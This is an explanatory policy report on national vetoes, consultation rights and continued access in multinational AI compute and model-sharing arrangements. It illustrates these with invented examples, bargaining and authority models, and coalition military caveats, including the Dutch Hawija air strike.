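# National vetoes and consultation rights over shared AI computing and AI models

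## What do states share in a joint AI arrangement, and what rights do they keep?

In a joint AI arrangement, two or more states agree to build an AI system together or use the same one. One state may supply land and electricity for a data centre while others send chips, money or engineers. Some arrangements are less equal, with a company in one country owning the model and an allied government paying to use it. In both cases, a state comes to depend on something it does not fully control, and governments that join often try to keep some powers for themselves.

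A *reserved national control right* is a power over the shared asset that a state keeps for itself when it joins. The most familiar is the veto, and weaker ones include the right to be told of a decision before it takes effect. Military coalitions and joint industrial programmes used such rights long before anyone considered them for AI. A *contributing state* provides money, chips, land, power, data, staff or forces to the arrangement. The *host state* has the shared system on its territory and is usually a contributor too.

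### Compute, weights and hosted access

Developers train an AI model once and then run it many times. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use.

*Compute* means the specialised chips on which developers train and run models, and the data centres that hold them. When states share compute, the hardware sits in the host state's territory and draws power from its grid, and the host can send officials into the data centre. A foreign partner that paid for a tenth of the chips has only a contract for a tenth of their computing time.

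A host state may have less control over shared computing than it seems to. Users reach many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services, so a system's location does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. Ownership does not determine this either, because most developers of *frontier models*, the most capable of their time, run them on chips that someone else owns, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found the same split between location and ownership further up the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam account for one, and activity there accounts for four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither the headquarters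 of a company nor activity on a state's territory is enough to give a government control.

States can also share compute while each keeps its own machines and data. GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, a method in which each centre trains on its own data and passes on only what the model has learned. Federated learning does not determine who gets the finished model.

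*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help. A state with the weights in its own data centre keeps a working model even if its partner ends the arrangement, though it will not get the next version.

A licence may limit what the state can lawfully do with that copy. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo urging mid-sized states to build models together, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) note that the licence for Meta's Llama models rules out most military uses, and conclude that defence planners should not rely on such models. The legal concern is fair, but a government that breaks a licence may face a lawsuit or a diplomatic dispute while the model keeps running, whereas a switch-off would stop the model.

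*Hosted access* is the use of a model over a network while someone else holds the weights. The user state has only an account, which the provider can close. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday in June 2026 and was offline by Friday, after a private letter from the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it.

Real arrangements mix these. Under a "digital embassy", such as the one Estonia has agreed with Luxembourg, a state keeps data, and increasingly computing, in another country under agreed legal protections. The state using the embassy has legal authority over the machines but cannot reach them if the host country blocks access. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, advise governments to settle before signing who has physical access to the building, which law prevails in an emergency,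 and how to leave the arrangement.

### Why states pool

The main reason for sharing is the fixed cost of training. If five states split the cost of a model equally, each pays a fifth and still gets the full model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, but a frontier developer needs several runs and many failed experiments. Abecassis and colleagues advise treating their projections with caution. They also cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a run will cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while their own trend line gives a little over $1 billion.

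Few governments could match on their own what America's biggest technology companies spend on computing clusters. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts that spending at about $670 billion in 2026, while the European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" comes to €20 billion over several years.

The other reason is fear of dependence. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race* counts 63 American or Chinese models among the world's 64 best large language models. The exception, from the French company Mistral, is about a year behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say that a state without leading models of its own must choose between dependency, if it adopts foreign systems, and weakness, if it holds back. They compare four ways to avoid this choice: buying access to closed models, adopting models whose weights are public, backing a national company, and joining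 a multinational partnership. They find that only the partnership passes all their tests of capability, sovereignty and cost.

That comparison needs some discounting because it sets three routes that states already use against one that nobody has built yet. The memo undervalues open models. It puts their lag behind the best closed models at three months in one passage and more than six in another, but either lag would be acceptable for many public services. A government content with last year's model can download the weights without negotiating. The case for pooling is strongest for states that need models near the frontier, or that expect the leading powers to stop the release of open weights on security grounds.

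Pooling also leaves states dependent on foreign hardware. The memo's plan assumes that American companies will keep supplying chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### How concentrated compute is

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of world AI compute, China at 15% and the EU at 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI and describe large clusters of chips as of May 2025. A chart in the memo, using October 2025 data, shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. (An H100-equivalent measures a chip's computing speed relative to Nvidia's H100.) These total about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world, so the percentages describe the clusters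 that researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

In a newer count, from October 2026, Epoch used customs records to trace where chips had gone. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the count.

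The American share stays at around three-quarters across methods, while the Chinese share varies considerably with the measure used. The same Taiwanese report gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though many of them are weaker models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), by a group that writes scenarios about Europe and AI, puts China at about 11% by electrical power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, as Epoch's estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

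Estimates of Europe's share vary less. Europe 2031 puts it at roughly 5%, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026) cites an estimate by the Brussels think tank Bruegel of about 5% for the EU and 78% for the United States.

These shares are by country, but companies own most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also hold around 70% of Europe's cloud market, so some of Europe's 5% is likely to be located in Europe but owned by American companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of more than 170 national projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that over three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. A veto that one government obtains from another may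 therefore cover chips that neither of them owns.

### The rights, from weakest to strongest

To see how the rights differ, suppose that three invented states, Northland, Eastland and Westland, build a data centre in Northland, link smaller centres in their own countries to it, and train a model together. The table shows Westland's rights.

| Right | What it allows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
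| Share of computing time | Use of a fixed part of the machine | Westland runs its flood forecasts on the tenth of the chips that it paid for. |
| Consultation right | A hearing before a decision, without power to stop it | Northland gives a month's notice that its army will use the model. Westland objects, and the army goes ahead. |
| Right of reference | A national officer may put an order to his or her own government first | A Westland engineer receives an order to give half the chips to a military task, and calls her ministry before she does it. |
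| Veto over use | Refusal of consent stops the use | Westland refuses to let the partners use the model to choose targets, and the plan stops. |
| Veto over new members or exports | Refusal keeps a newcomer out or blocks a transfer | Eastland wants to sell the weights to a fourth state. Westland says no, and the sale fails. |
| Withdrawal of contribution | The state takes back what it put in | Westland disconnects its own data centre and calls its engineers home. |

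Military coalitions have names for two forms of the veto over use. A *national caveat* is a limit that a state sets in advance on how the coalition may use that state's forces, and a *red card* is a designated national officer's refusal of a particular task or target.

The order is rough because each right's force depends on the circumstances. A right of reference only causes a delay if a Northland engineer can do the job instead, but it amounts to a veto if nobody else can. Withdrawal comes last because it needs no one's agreement, yet it may achieve little. Westland can unplug chips at home, but it cannot easily recover money it spent on chips in Northland or recall weights its partners have already copied. These limits matter for the many states with little hardware to contribute. Only 33 countries host data centres fit for AI work, and 24 have the kind needed to train advanced models,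 according to an Oxford analysis reported in 2025 by the Croatian magazine Mreža in *Globalna AI računalna središta*.

A government can also hold a veto over a data centre in which it has no stake. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad makes up about a fifth of China's supply, and doubts whether Washington will enforce the rule. If it does, the US will have a say over the customers of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, because the owner needs American chips.

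### Stopping a partner and keeping one's own access

The share of computing time ranks as the weakest right in the table because it gives Westland no say over anyone else. It is also the only right listed that concerns Westland's own use of the system. The others let Westland influence, delay or stop what its partners do, or leave the arrangement.

A veto lets a state block its partners' uses of a shared AI system when those uses need its consent, but it does not guarantee the state's own access. Suppose a new government in Northland cuts the foreign connections to the data centre. Westland's flood forecasters can no longer log in, and its veto does not help because Northland is not seeking its consent. If Westland instead had no veto but had a copy of the model's weights and enough chips at home to run them, it could keep using the model after the cutoff. However, it could not stop Northland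 from using its own copy to choose targets.

How partners share a model determines what kind of assurance they can have. If one central body runs the model for everyone, all use passes through it, so a veto can be enforced there, but every member loses service if it closes. If each member gets a copy of the weights, each can keep using the model alone, but a veto over use becomes a promise that the others may break in private. Abecassis and colleagues leave this choice to the founding members of their proposed partnership and assume licensing only as an illustration. Much of the value of the "guaranteed access" they promise depends on which arrangement the members choose.

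Vetoes also have a drawback for the state that asks for them, because partners will usually want the same in return. If all three states must consent to each new use, Westland can block a use by Northland's army, and Eastland can block one by Westland's hospitals.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group is easier to trust than a single supplier because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from everyone. That seems right for a general cut-off, but it gives less protection to one member that has fallen out with all the others. Europe 2031 argues instead that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute, though a 5% share gives little leverage.

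To keep a shared model running after a dispute with its partners, a state needs a copy of the weights, chips and power at home, and people who know how to operate them. Even a state with all of these will need new chips in a few years, which it must again buy from American suppliers, in most cases under an American export licence.

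## When does a reserved right give real assurance?

Westland has the right to veto the Northland army's use of the shared model to choose targets. The veto prevents this use only if Westland finds out in time, has some means of stopping it, and is willing to accept the dispute that follows.

### Four conditions for an effective refusal

The same four conditions apply to any right to refuse. Call a use *prohibited* if it breaks limits that the state has set. The chance that the state stops a prohibited use is then:

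P(learns of it) × P(learns in time, given that it learns) × P(has the means, given that it learns in time) × P(is willing, given all the rest)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying overall rates instead would give the wrong answer, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a vigilant party and an indifferent one might each govern a state half the time. The vigilant party discovers and refuses every prohibited use, while the indifferent party discovers and refuses none. The state therefore learns of half the uses and is willing to refuse half the time. Multiplying those two rates gives a quarter, but the state stops half the uses, because it is willing to refuse whenever it learns of one.

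The table works through two cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Crew flying its own aircraft | Host told of a site's functions but not its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the use | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Learns in time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Has the means to stop it | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Is willing to bear the cost | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Stops the use** | **about 0.57** | **about 0.015** |

The crew belongs to a coalition air force and comes from a country whose officer holds a red card. It usually receives the target before take-off, and nobody else can fly the aircraft. The main weakness is political, because the crew's government may let a doubtful strike go ahead to avoid upsetting its allies. The host resembles a state with a foreign listening station on its soil. Australians have long worried about being in this position with Pine Gap, the intelligence site they share with the United States.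 The host knows that the station intercepts signals but not whose signals or for what operation. Its officials cannot switch off a single task, and their other options, such as cutting the power or expelling the foreign staff, are so drastic that they would rarely use them.

Improving one condition alone does little for the host. If it were certain to learn of every prohibited use, its chance of stopping one would rise from 1.5% to 5%. A reliable off switch without better information would raise it to 7.5%. Having both the switch and timely knowledge of every task would raise it to 50%. A host that negotiates for briefings and leaves the controls for later may therefore get very little. The crew's three practical conditions are already nearly met, and perfecting them would raise its chance from 57% to 70%. A government certain to refuse would instead raise it to 81%.

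These figures are for a single use, and a long record can make a right look either stronger or weaker than it is. If a coalition gives the crew five prohibited tasks and each case is independent, the crew has only about a 6% chance of stopping all five. On the same assumption, the host has a 78% chance of stopping at least one of 100 prohibited uses. A host government could point to that one refusal for years as proof that its right works, although about 98 of the 100 uses would have gone ahead. Assuming independence also overstates the host's chance of stopping at least one, because secrecy that hides one task from the host usually hides the next.

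### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the gap between holding a right to decide and controlling what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right *formal authority* and the effective control *real authority*. In their model a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a division manager, suggests one. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect:

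EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and α is 0.5. The principal gets her choice in 20% of cases and the agent gets his in 64%. In the remaining 16%, nobody is informed and nothing happens. The principal has formal authority in every case, but the agent decides more than three times as often.

A state with a veto over its partners' use of a shared AI system is in the same position as the principal. If its officials cannot judge a request, they will tend to approve it, because most requests are harmless and refusing one blindly would usually annoy a partner for no benefit. The knowledge part of the four-part test therefore requires enough information to judge a request, not just notice of it. A ministry that receives a daily list of job numbers, for example, is notified of every job but cannot tell which ones break its limits.

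This result assumes that the principal would rather have the agent's project than none at all, which may not be true of a veto holder. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would do her real harm and the agent can give her evidence that she can check, she can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. States could copy this by agreeing that silence counts as refusal and that the partner who wants a new use must supply the proof. The proof would have to be something that Westland's engineers could verify for themselves, such as records that Northland cannot alter.

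Their other results suggest that urgency and a large number of decisions both weaken the holder of a reserved right. When a project will soon be obsolete, the principal investigates it briefly or not at all before approving it. An officer with ten minutes to decide on a military task is in much the same position. A principal with many subordinates also examines each of them less closely. Shared AI systems may handle thousands of jobs a day, which would stretch any national liaison office.

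Spreading the right among several states can reduce or increase checking. If five owners share the benefit of a check, each gets only a fifth of it and is tempted to leave the work to the others. However, Aghion and Tirole find that many light checks can catch more than one heavy one if the cost of checking rises steeply with effort. Partners whose interests conflict also have more reason to check for themselves, so allies that trust one another could end up less well informed than allies that do not.

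The result most awkward for advocates of strong vetoes is that an agent tells the principal less when she could use the information to overrule him. In the model, he shares early information only if the value to him of her favourite project, as a fraction of the value of his own favourite, exceeds his chance of getting his own way while she is uninformed. An agent who expects to be informed 80% of the time therefore keeps quiet unless her favourite is worth more than 80% as much to him as his own. An agent she cannot overrule does not have this reason to withhold information. A partner may thus speak more frankly to a state with only a consultation right than to one with a veto, so in the four-part test a stronger means of stopping a use could reduce the holder's knowledge. The effect can reverse when the two sides want similar things, and the article gives no data on its size. It is still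 a reason to write reporting duties into an agreement separately from the veto, so that the holder does not depend on its partner's goodwill for information.

Timing also affects whether a holder is willing to use her right. If she can stop a project only after it has started, and stopping it does her some harm, she will step in only when the stakes outweigh that harm. A right to approve in advance has no such threshold. For shared AI, this favours requiring consent before a new use begins over letting a state object later, when its partner has already built a service on the system.

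The model assumes that the principal can enforce her decision. States cannot, so an older idea about ownership is relevant. Aghion and Tirole recount that Grossman and Hart in 1986 and Hart and Moore in 1990 linked authority to owning an asset, because the owner decides how to use it. Contracts cannot list every future use, and economists call the owner's power to decide the uses a contract leaves open *residual control rights*.

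Suppose the founding agreement for the Northland data centre allows flood forecasting and medical research and bans the choice of military targets. Three years later, Northland's army wants to use the model to plan its supply convoys. The agreement does not mention this use, so the decision falls to whoever owns the machines and employs the people who run them. Westland could protect itself with a clause requiring consent for every unlisted use, but it would still need a way to enforce the clause inside Northland's building. The crew in the table does not face this problem, because its own state owns the aircraft and pays the pilots. The capabilities of AI models change quickly, so a list of uses written at the founding is likely to have large gaps within a few years. Residual control may therefore matter more here than it does for a pipeline or a bridge.

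### How long can a state manage without its partners?

Even a perfect veto would not keep Westland's flood forecasts running after Northland disconnects it. A test for continued access must compare how long the state can keep operating after a cut-off with how long it would take to put a replacement in place. If the state can operate until the replacement is ready, its service continues. Otherwise, it goes without the service for the difference between the two times.

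With only hosted access, Westland's operating time is zero. If moving to another provider takes three months, the forecasters lose three months. If Westland instead has a copy of the weights and chips that should last four years, and new chips take eighteen months to arrive, it appears safe, with two and a half years to spare.

The comparison has to hold for everything the service needs. If Northland's engineers maintain Westland's machines and go home a month after the dispute begins, and Westland needs six months to train replacements, the service stops for five months even if Westland has the weights and the chips. Governments that count only hardware may miss such gaps. They can find them by running the service for a week without outside help.

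Replacement time also depends on the reason for the cut-off. A state in a dispute with one company can sign a contract with a rival, but a state facing an American export restriction may lose every American supplier at once. Other countries under the same restriction would then be seeking the same few replacements, which would lengthen the wait. A plan to switch to another American provider within three months would fail if all American suppliers were cut off, which is the case that worries governments most.

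"Operating" needs a definition as well. A model on Westland's own machines gradually falls behind newer ones. This hardly matters for flood forecasts, but a cyber-defence agency might find a year-old model inadequate against attackers using the latest ones. The test could therefore give different results for the agency and the forecasters even if they held identical copies of the weights.

### Why an unused veto may be powerful or empty

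A simple bargaining model shows why an unused veto proves neither that a government's partners respect its limits, as the government may claim, nor that the veto is worthless, as critics say.

The model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of votes on local budgets. An official proposes a level of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law has set in advance. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews later work that applies the idea to American presidents and Congress.

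Suppose Northland and Westland are deciding how many tenths of the shared system's time Northland's army may use. The current figure is 0, Northland wants 10 and Westland wants 3. Each side cares only about how far the outcome is from what it wants. Northland makes one offer, and if Westland refuses, the figure stays at 0.

Westland's ideal is 3, and 0 and 6 are equally far from it, so any offer up to 6 is at least as good for Westland as staying at 0. Northland knows this and offers 6, which Westland accepts. In general, the highest figure the holder accepts is twice its ideal minus the status quo, and the proposer offers that or its own ideal, whichever is lower.

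In the basic model, using a veto carries no penalty. Now suppose that it brings Westland a penalty, such as a trade dispute or the loss of an ally's help, measured on the same scale. Refusal then leaves Westland worse off by 3 plus the penalty, so it accepts any offer up to 6 plus the penalty.

| Cost to Westland of using its veto | Highest offer it accepts | Northland's offer | Vetoes seen |
|---|---|---|---|
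| 0 | 6 | 6 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | none |

With no veto, Northland would take 10. A free veto therefore cuts the army's share by four tenths of the machine, and a veto that costs 4 or more changes nothing. Every row has zero refusals, so counting refusals would not reveal this difference. Cameron and McCarty conclude that, in the basic model, the frequency of vetoes gives no information about how much power the veto confers. *Models of Veto Bargaining* (2010), a chapter on the presidential veto, calls the mechanism "the power of anticipated response".

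A third possible cause of silence is that the two governments do not disagree enough for the veto to matter. If Westland wanted 5 or more, it would accept 10 without complaint and leave its veto unused.

Even with the free veto, Westland is only as well off at 6 as at 0. Northland gets the whole benefit of the deal because it makes the offer. If Westland made the offer and Northland could only accept or refuse, Westland would offer 3, and Northland would accept because 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is. Here, a right to draft the rules for new uses would be worth more to Westland than a right to reject them.

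The fall-back matters as much as the veto. If refusal left the army with 2 tenths instead of none, Westland would reject anything above 4. Romer and Rosenthal show more generally that the worse the fall-back is for the voters, the more the proposer can extract. Their example is Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit based on each district's 1916 spending. In many districts the limit was zero, so voters who rejected a large budget risked having no money for schools. Romer and Rosenthal predicted larger school budgets in these districts, other things being equal, but left the test for later work. Similarly, if Westland's refusal would shut down the whole shared data centre, including Westland's own flood forecasts, Northland can ask for a great deal. A state that passes the replacement-time test can bear the consequences of refusing, so continued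 access strengthens a veto.

A partner may also change the fall-back before anyone bargains. Suppose Northland's army starts using 7 tenths of the system and Westland objects afterwards. Westland can block a further increase, but a return to 3 tenths needs Northland's consent. American presidents have used their veto in this way, as Cameron explains in *The Presidential Veto*. An agency acts at the president's direction, Congress passes a bill to reverse the action, and the president vetoes the bill. In 2008 George W. Bush vetoed a ban on the CIA's use of waterboarding, Congress failed to override him, and the practice remained available. Under a rule of unanimity, a host that acts before consulting its partners has the same advantage.

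The bargaining example also assumes that Northland asks, which it might not. If Westland loses nothing by using its veto, it is sure to be willing to use it, so only the other three parts of the test (knowledge, timing and means) can fail. The chance that all three hold is 0.81 for the crew and 0.03 for the host. Suppose that Northland takes 10 without asking and falls back to 0 if Westland stops it. Its expected loss is 10 times Westland's chance of stopping it, compared with a sure loss of 4 if it offers 6. Northland will therefore ask only if that chance is at least 0.4, so a partner facing the crew would ask and one facing the host would go ahead without asking. Penalties for breaking the agreement would lower the threshold, but only if Westland found out about the breach.

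Real bargaining can involve repeated offers, but repetition does not change the result if each side knows what the other wants, according to a 2002 proof by Primo that Cameron and McCarty describe. Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, argue that the take-it-or-leave-it model is too restrictive because it assumes a united Congress and leaves presidents unable to make credible threats. Allied governments also negotiate for months and trade favours across subjects, so Westland might get something better than 6. The point about silence holds whatever the exact figure, since any partner that foresees a refusal has a reason to avoid provoking one.

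### Telling a deterrent veto from a dead one

When a holder refuses, the usual explanation is that the proposer misjudged what the holder would accept. Suppose Northland does not know whether Westland wants 3 or 4. An offer of 6 is safe, while an offer of 8 succeeds only if Westland wants 4. Northland does better by offering 8 if it thinks the chance that Westland wants 3 is below one in four, but Westland will sometimes refuse. A visible veto therefore suggests surprise or disagreement, and a powerful veto that everybody understands may never appear in the record.

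This makes a record without refusals weak evidence of whether a veto is powerful. Suppose a powerful veto has a 20% chance of producing at least one refusal in a decade, and an ineffective one has a 2% chance (both numbers are invented). An observer who initially thinks the two are equally likely and then sees ten years without a refusal should lower the probability of a powerful veto from 50% to about 45%.

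Counts of refusals also mix large and small matters. In June 1947 President Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labour law, and a week later he vetoed a private bill for the guardian of one child. Congress overrode only the first veto, so a tally would show one success in two even though he lost on the far more important bill. Cameron counts 434 presidential vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of all the laws that Congress passed. The rate reached 20% for very important laws when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Counts of refusals in a coalition or a joint programme should likewise separate important requests from routine ones.

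Researchers can get better evidence by comparing a partner's first plans with what it eventually did, to see whether the plans moved towards the holder's limits. Cameron made a similar comparison for bills that Congress passed again after a veto, and found that their content commonly shifted towards the president's position. He also found that compromise was common after a president threatened a veto. For shared AI, the equivalent would be a request that Northland narrowed or withdrew after Westland objected. A request that went through unchanged after repeated objections would suggest that the veto has no effect.

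A change of government offers another way to test whether a veto is usable. If a stricter party takes office in Westland and wants 2 instead of 3, Northland's best offer drops from 6 to 4 when Westland can use its veto freely, but stays at 10 when using it would be too damaging. The test is fairly clean if little else changes at the same time, but elections often bring other shifts in foreign policy that could explain a partner's new caution.

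The most helpful evidence would come from comparing states that hold the right with states that lack it. Cameron and McCarty expect a president with a veto to face fewer laws he opposes than one without. Researchers cannot test this directly on American presidents because, as Cameron notes, all of them have had the veto. In an international coalition or consortium, though, some members may hold vetoes while others have only consultation rights, and a researcher could compare how often the group acts against each member's stated wishes. But the members with vetoes will often be the larger contributors, and their partners might defer to them even without a veto. A good comparison would therefore match a veto holder with a member of similar weight that lacks one.

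The rows of the bargaining table differ in how much using the right would harm its holder, so that harm needs its own evidence. Cameron cites a study by Groseclose and McCarty of presidents' approval ratings from 1956 to 1992, which found that major vetoes under divided government reduced the president's popularity and minor ones did not. For allies, the evidence would be retaliation after past refusals, or cabinet papers showing that ministers dropped an objection for fear of it. A holder that refuses small requests but never a large one may face greater harm from refusing when the stakes are higher. It may also be choosing to save its refusals, like the superiors Aghion and Tirole describe, who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing what the holder did when a large request broke its limits.

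Aghion and Tirole warn that any count of overrulings needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Planners' drafts, internal guidance on what each ally will accept, and interviews with liaison officers could reveal these missing proposals. But a missing proposal doesn't always mean that the veto prevented the use, because a planner who expects a refusal may give the task to another country's crew or run it on a machine that the veto holder cannot see. The veto then only keeps the holder from taking part, though that may be all that some governments want.

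Some vetoes can be ruled out as real assurance without any record of bargaining. If Westland's officials cannot list what Northland ran last month, or have never tried to halt a job, Northland has little reason to fear a refusal, so the veto probably deters little. An auditor with access to the site could check both in a few days.

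## How often do states refuse in coalition operations?

A government that sends troops or aircraft to a coalition keeps *full command* of them, which includes the power to bring them home. It gives the coalition's commander *operational control*, the power to assign them tasks within agreed limits. Its soldiers therefore answer to two chains of command. Mello and Saideman (2019), in *The politics of multinational military operations*, describe this transfer of control as conditional and temporary, because every contingent includes somebody with the authority to refuse.

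In 2004 a Canadian general, Rick Hillier, commanded the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. He could not use the Canadian troops there without asking a Canadian colonel, who often said no, and to overrule the colonel he had to call Ottawa. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) reports that Hillier frequently used other countries' troops instead and called the Canadian contingent "CAN'T BATs", a pun on the NATO abbreviation CANBAT.

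### Limits set in advance

The colonel was working under national caveats. The most common ones in Afghanistan limited where a contingent could go and whether it could attack. *NATO at War* (2009), an earlier draft of Auerswald and Saideman's study, mentions more specific caveats from a country that kept its troops in at night, one that would not let them serve beside soldiers from a historical rival, and one that apparently refused to carry Afghans in its helicopters even if they were injured.

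One German caveat restricted the sharing of information. Germany's mandate for ISAF ruled out any part in Operation Enduring Freedom, the separate American-led campaign against terrorism. German planes took reconnaissance pictures for ISAF, but Germany would not distribute pictures that others might use for that campaign. The United States and Britain took part in both operations, so some pictures may have reached only part of ISAF or nobody at all. A state that contributes data to a shared AI system might want a similar limit on how others use it.

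Governments normally tell the coalition about their official caveats, and NATO staffs have tracked them in spreadsheets since at least the Bosnian operations of the 1990s. Unofficial caveats are harder to plan around because commanders may discover them only in a crisis. Several NATO officers told Saideman and Auerswald that this may have happened in Kosovo in 2008, when violence broke out in Mitrovica. Officers also spoke of "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves to avoid a political row at home.

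Caveats reduce the number of observable refusals. *National restrictions in multinational military operations* (Mello, 2019) traces how domestic law and politics produced caveats in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Germany sent aircraft armed with missiles for suppressing Serbian air defences, while Norway sent F-16 fighters but ruled out using them for ground attacks. Planners who knew this had no reason to ask a Norwegian pilot to bomb a bridge, so no Norwegian officer had to refuse. Canada set a narrower limit, declaring that it would strike certain targets only at night, when fewer civilians would be at risk, according to Defense One's *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2019).

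### One air strike, step by step

A red card lets a state refuse missions that its caveats don't already rule out. The best public account of how one works comes from a Dutch inquiry into a strike that killed dozens of civilians. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) recounts that Dutch forces attacked an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija on the night of 2 to 3 June 2015. The strike was part of Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against the Islamic State.

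The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the commission that investigated, set out six steps for a planned strike:

1. Analysts pick out a possible target and describe what it does for the enemy.
2. They watch it with satellites, drones and sometimes informants to learn who comes and goes. American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, each record whether they agree with the analysis.
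3. A team at the air operations centre in Qatar chooses the weapon and the aiming points and estimates the damage to the surroundings. If the estimate is too high, the team tries another weapon, a different fuse setting or a new angle of attack.
4. The coalition commander decides whether to strike. The country whose aircraft would carry out the attack says whether it is willing, after its red card holder has checked the plan against the law of war and national rules.
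5. The crew flies the mission.
6. The country that carried out the strike and the United States each assess the damage.

The Dutch check comes at the fourth step. Dutch officers in Qatar could approve strikes likely to damage nearby buildings, but only if the estimate showed no civilian casualties. At the time of the Hawija strike, however, the red card holder was the commander of the F-16 detachment in Jordan. Defence minister Kajsa Ollongren confirmed this in a written answer in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Jasper van Dijk (SP)* (2023). The officer responsible for the Dutch aircraft was therefore also responsible for checking the orders they received. From 2018, the red card holder was a Dutch officer in Qatar.

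Ollongren explained that the coalition cannot give Dutch units an order that fails the check. The card therefore keeps Dutch aircraft off the mission, but it does not take the target off the coalition's list, and the commander can look for another country's aircraft.

The Dutch could reliably refuse, but they were much less able to judge what they were approving. Most of the intelligence came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Dutch officers in Qatar gained access to some of it only at the fourth step. The rules loosened a little in the spring of 2015, and the Americans sometimes let the officers read over their shoulders. One officer told the Commissie that he could sometimes tell from the Americans' faces what they thought of a plan.

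The senior Dutch representative at the American headquarters in Florida described a working agreement not to question the intelligence he was shown. He also recalled a rule that a target needed at least three separate sources, one more than he believed the Netherlands itself required. That gave some protection, but the Dutch had to trust that the sources were separate. Their own military intelligence service did not help check the quality of the material. The Commissie found no sign that anyone had worked out before the mission what intelligence the Netherlands would need for itself.

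The damage estimate left out secondary explosions, which matter when the target is a bomb factory. The American method excludes them, including those from stored ammunition, because nobody can predict them consistently, and relies on the commander's judgement instead. According to the American instructions, most incidents of unintended damage result from misidentified targets. Those mistakes happen in the first two steps, before the red card holder sees the plan.

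Under the four-part test for a refusal, the Dutch could stop their own aircraft but had little of the knowledge they needed to decide when to do so. The earlier example assumed that a hypothetical crew had a 95% chance of learning that a task was prohibited. The Hawija procedure suggests that this figure is too high for a country outside the inner intelligence circle.

The Netherlands gained influence, according to the Commissie, by placing a military intelligence analyst in the coalition's target development cell in mid-2016. The cell prepared targets for the coalition to consider, and some of those it proposed had considerable Dutch input. The Netherlands could have joined earlier. American generals had advised such postings in 2014, and the Netherlands had turned down two planning jobs in Qatar because its officers would not have seen all the information. Since July 2020, Dutch red card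 holders have had explicit instructions to ask about the risk to civilians.

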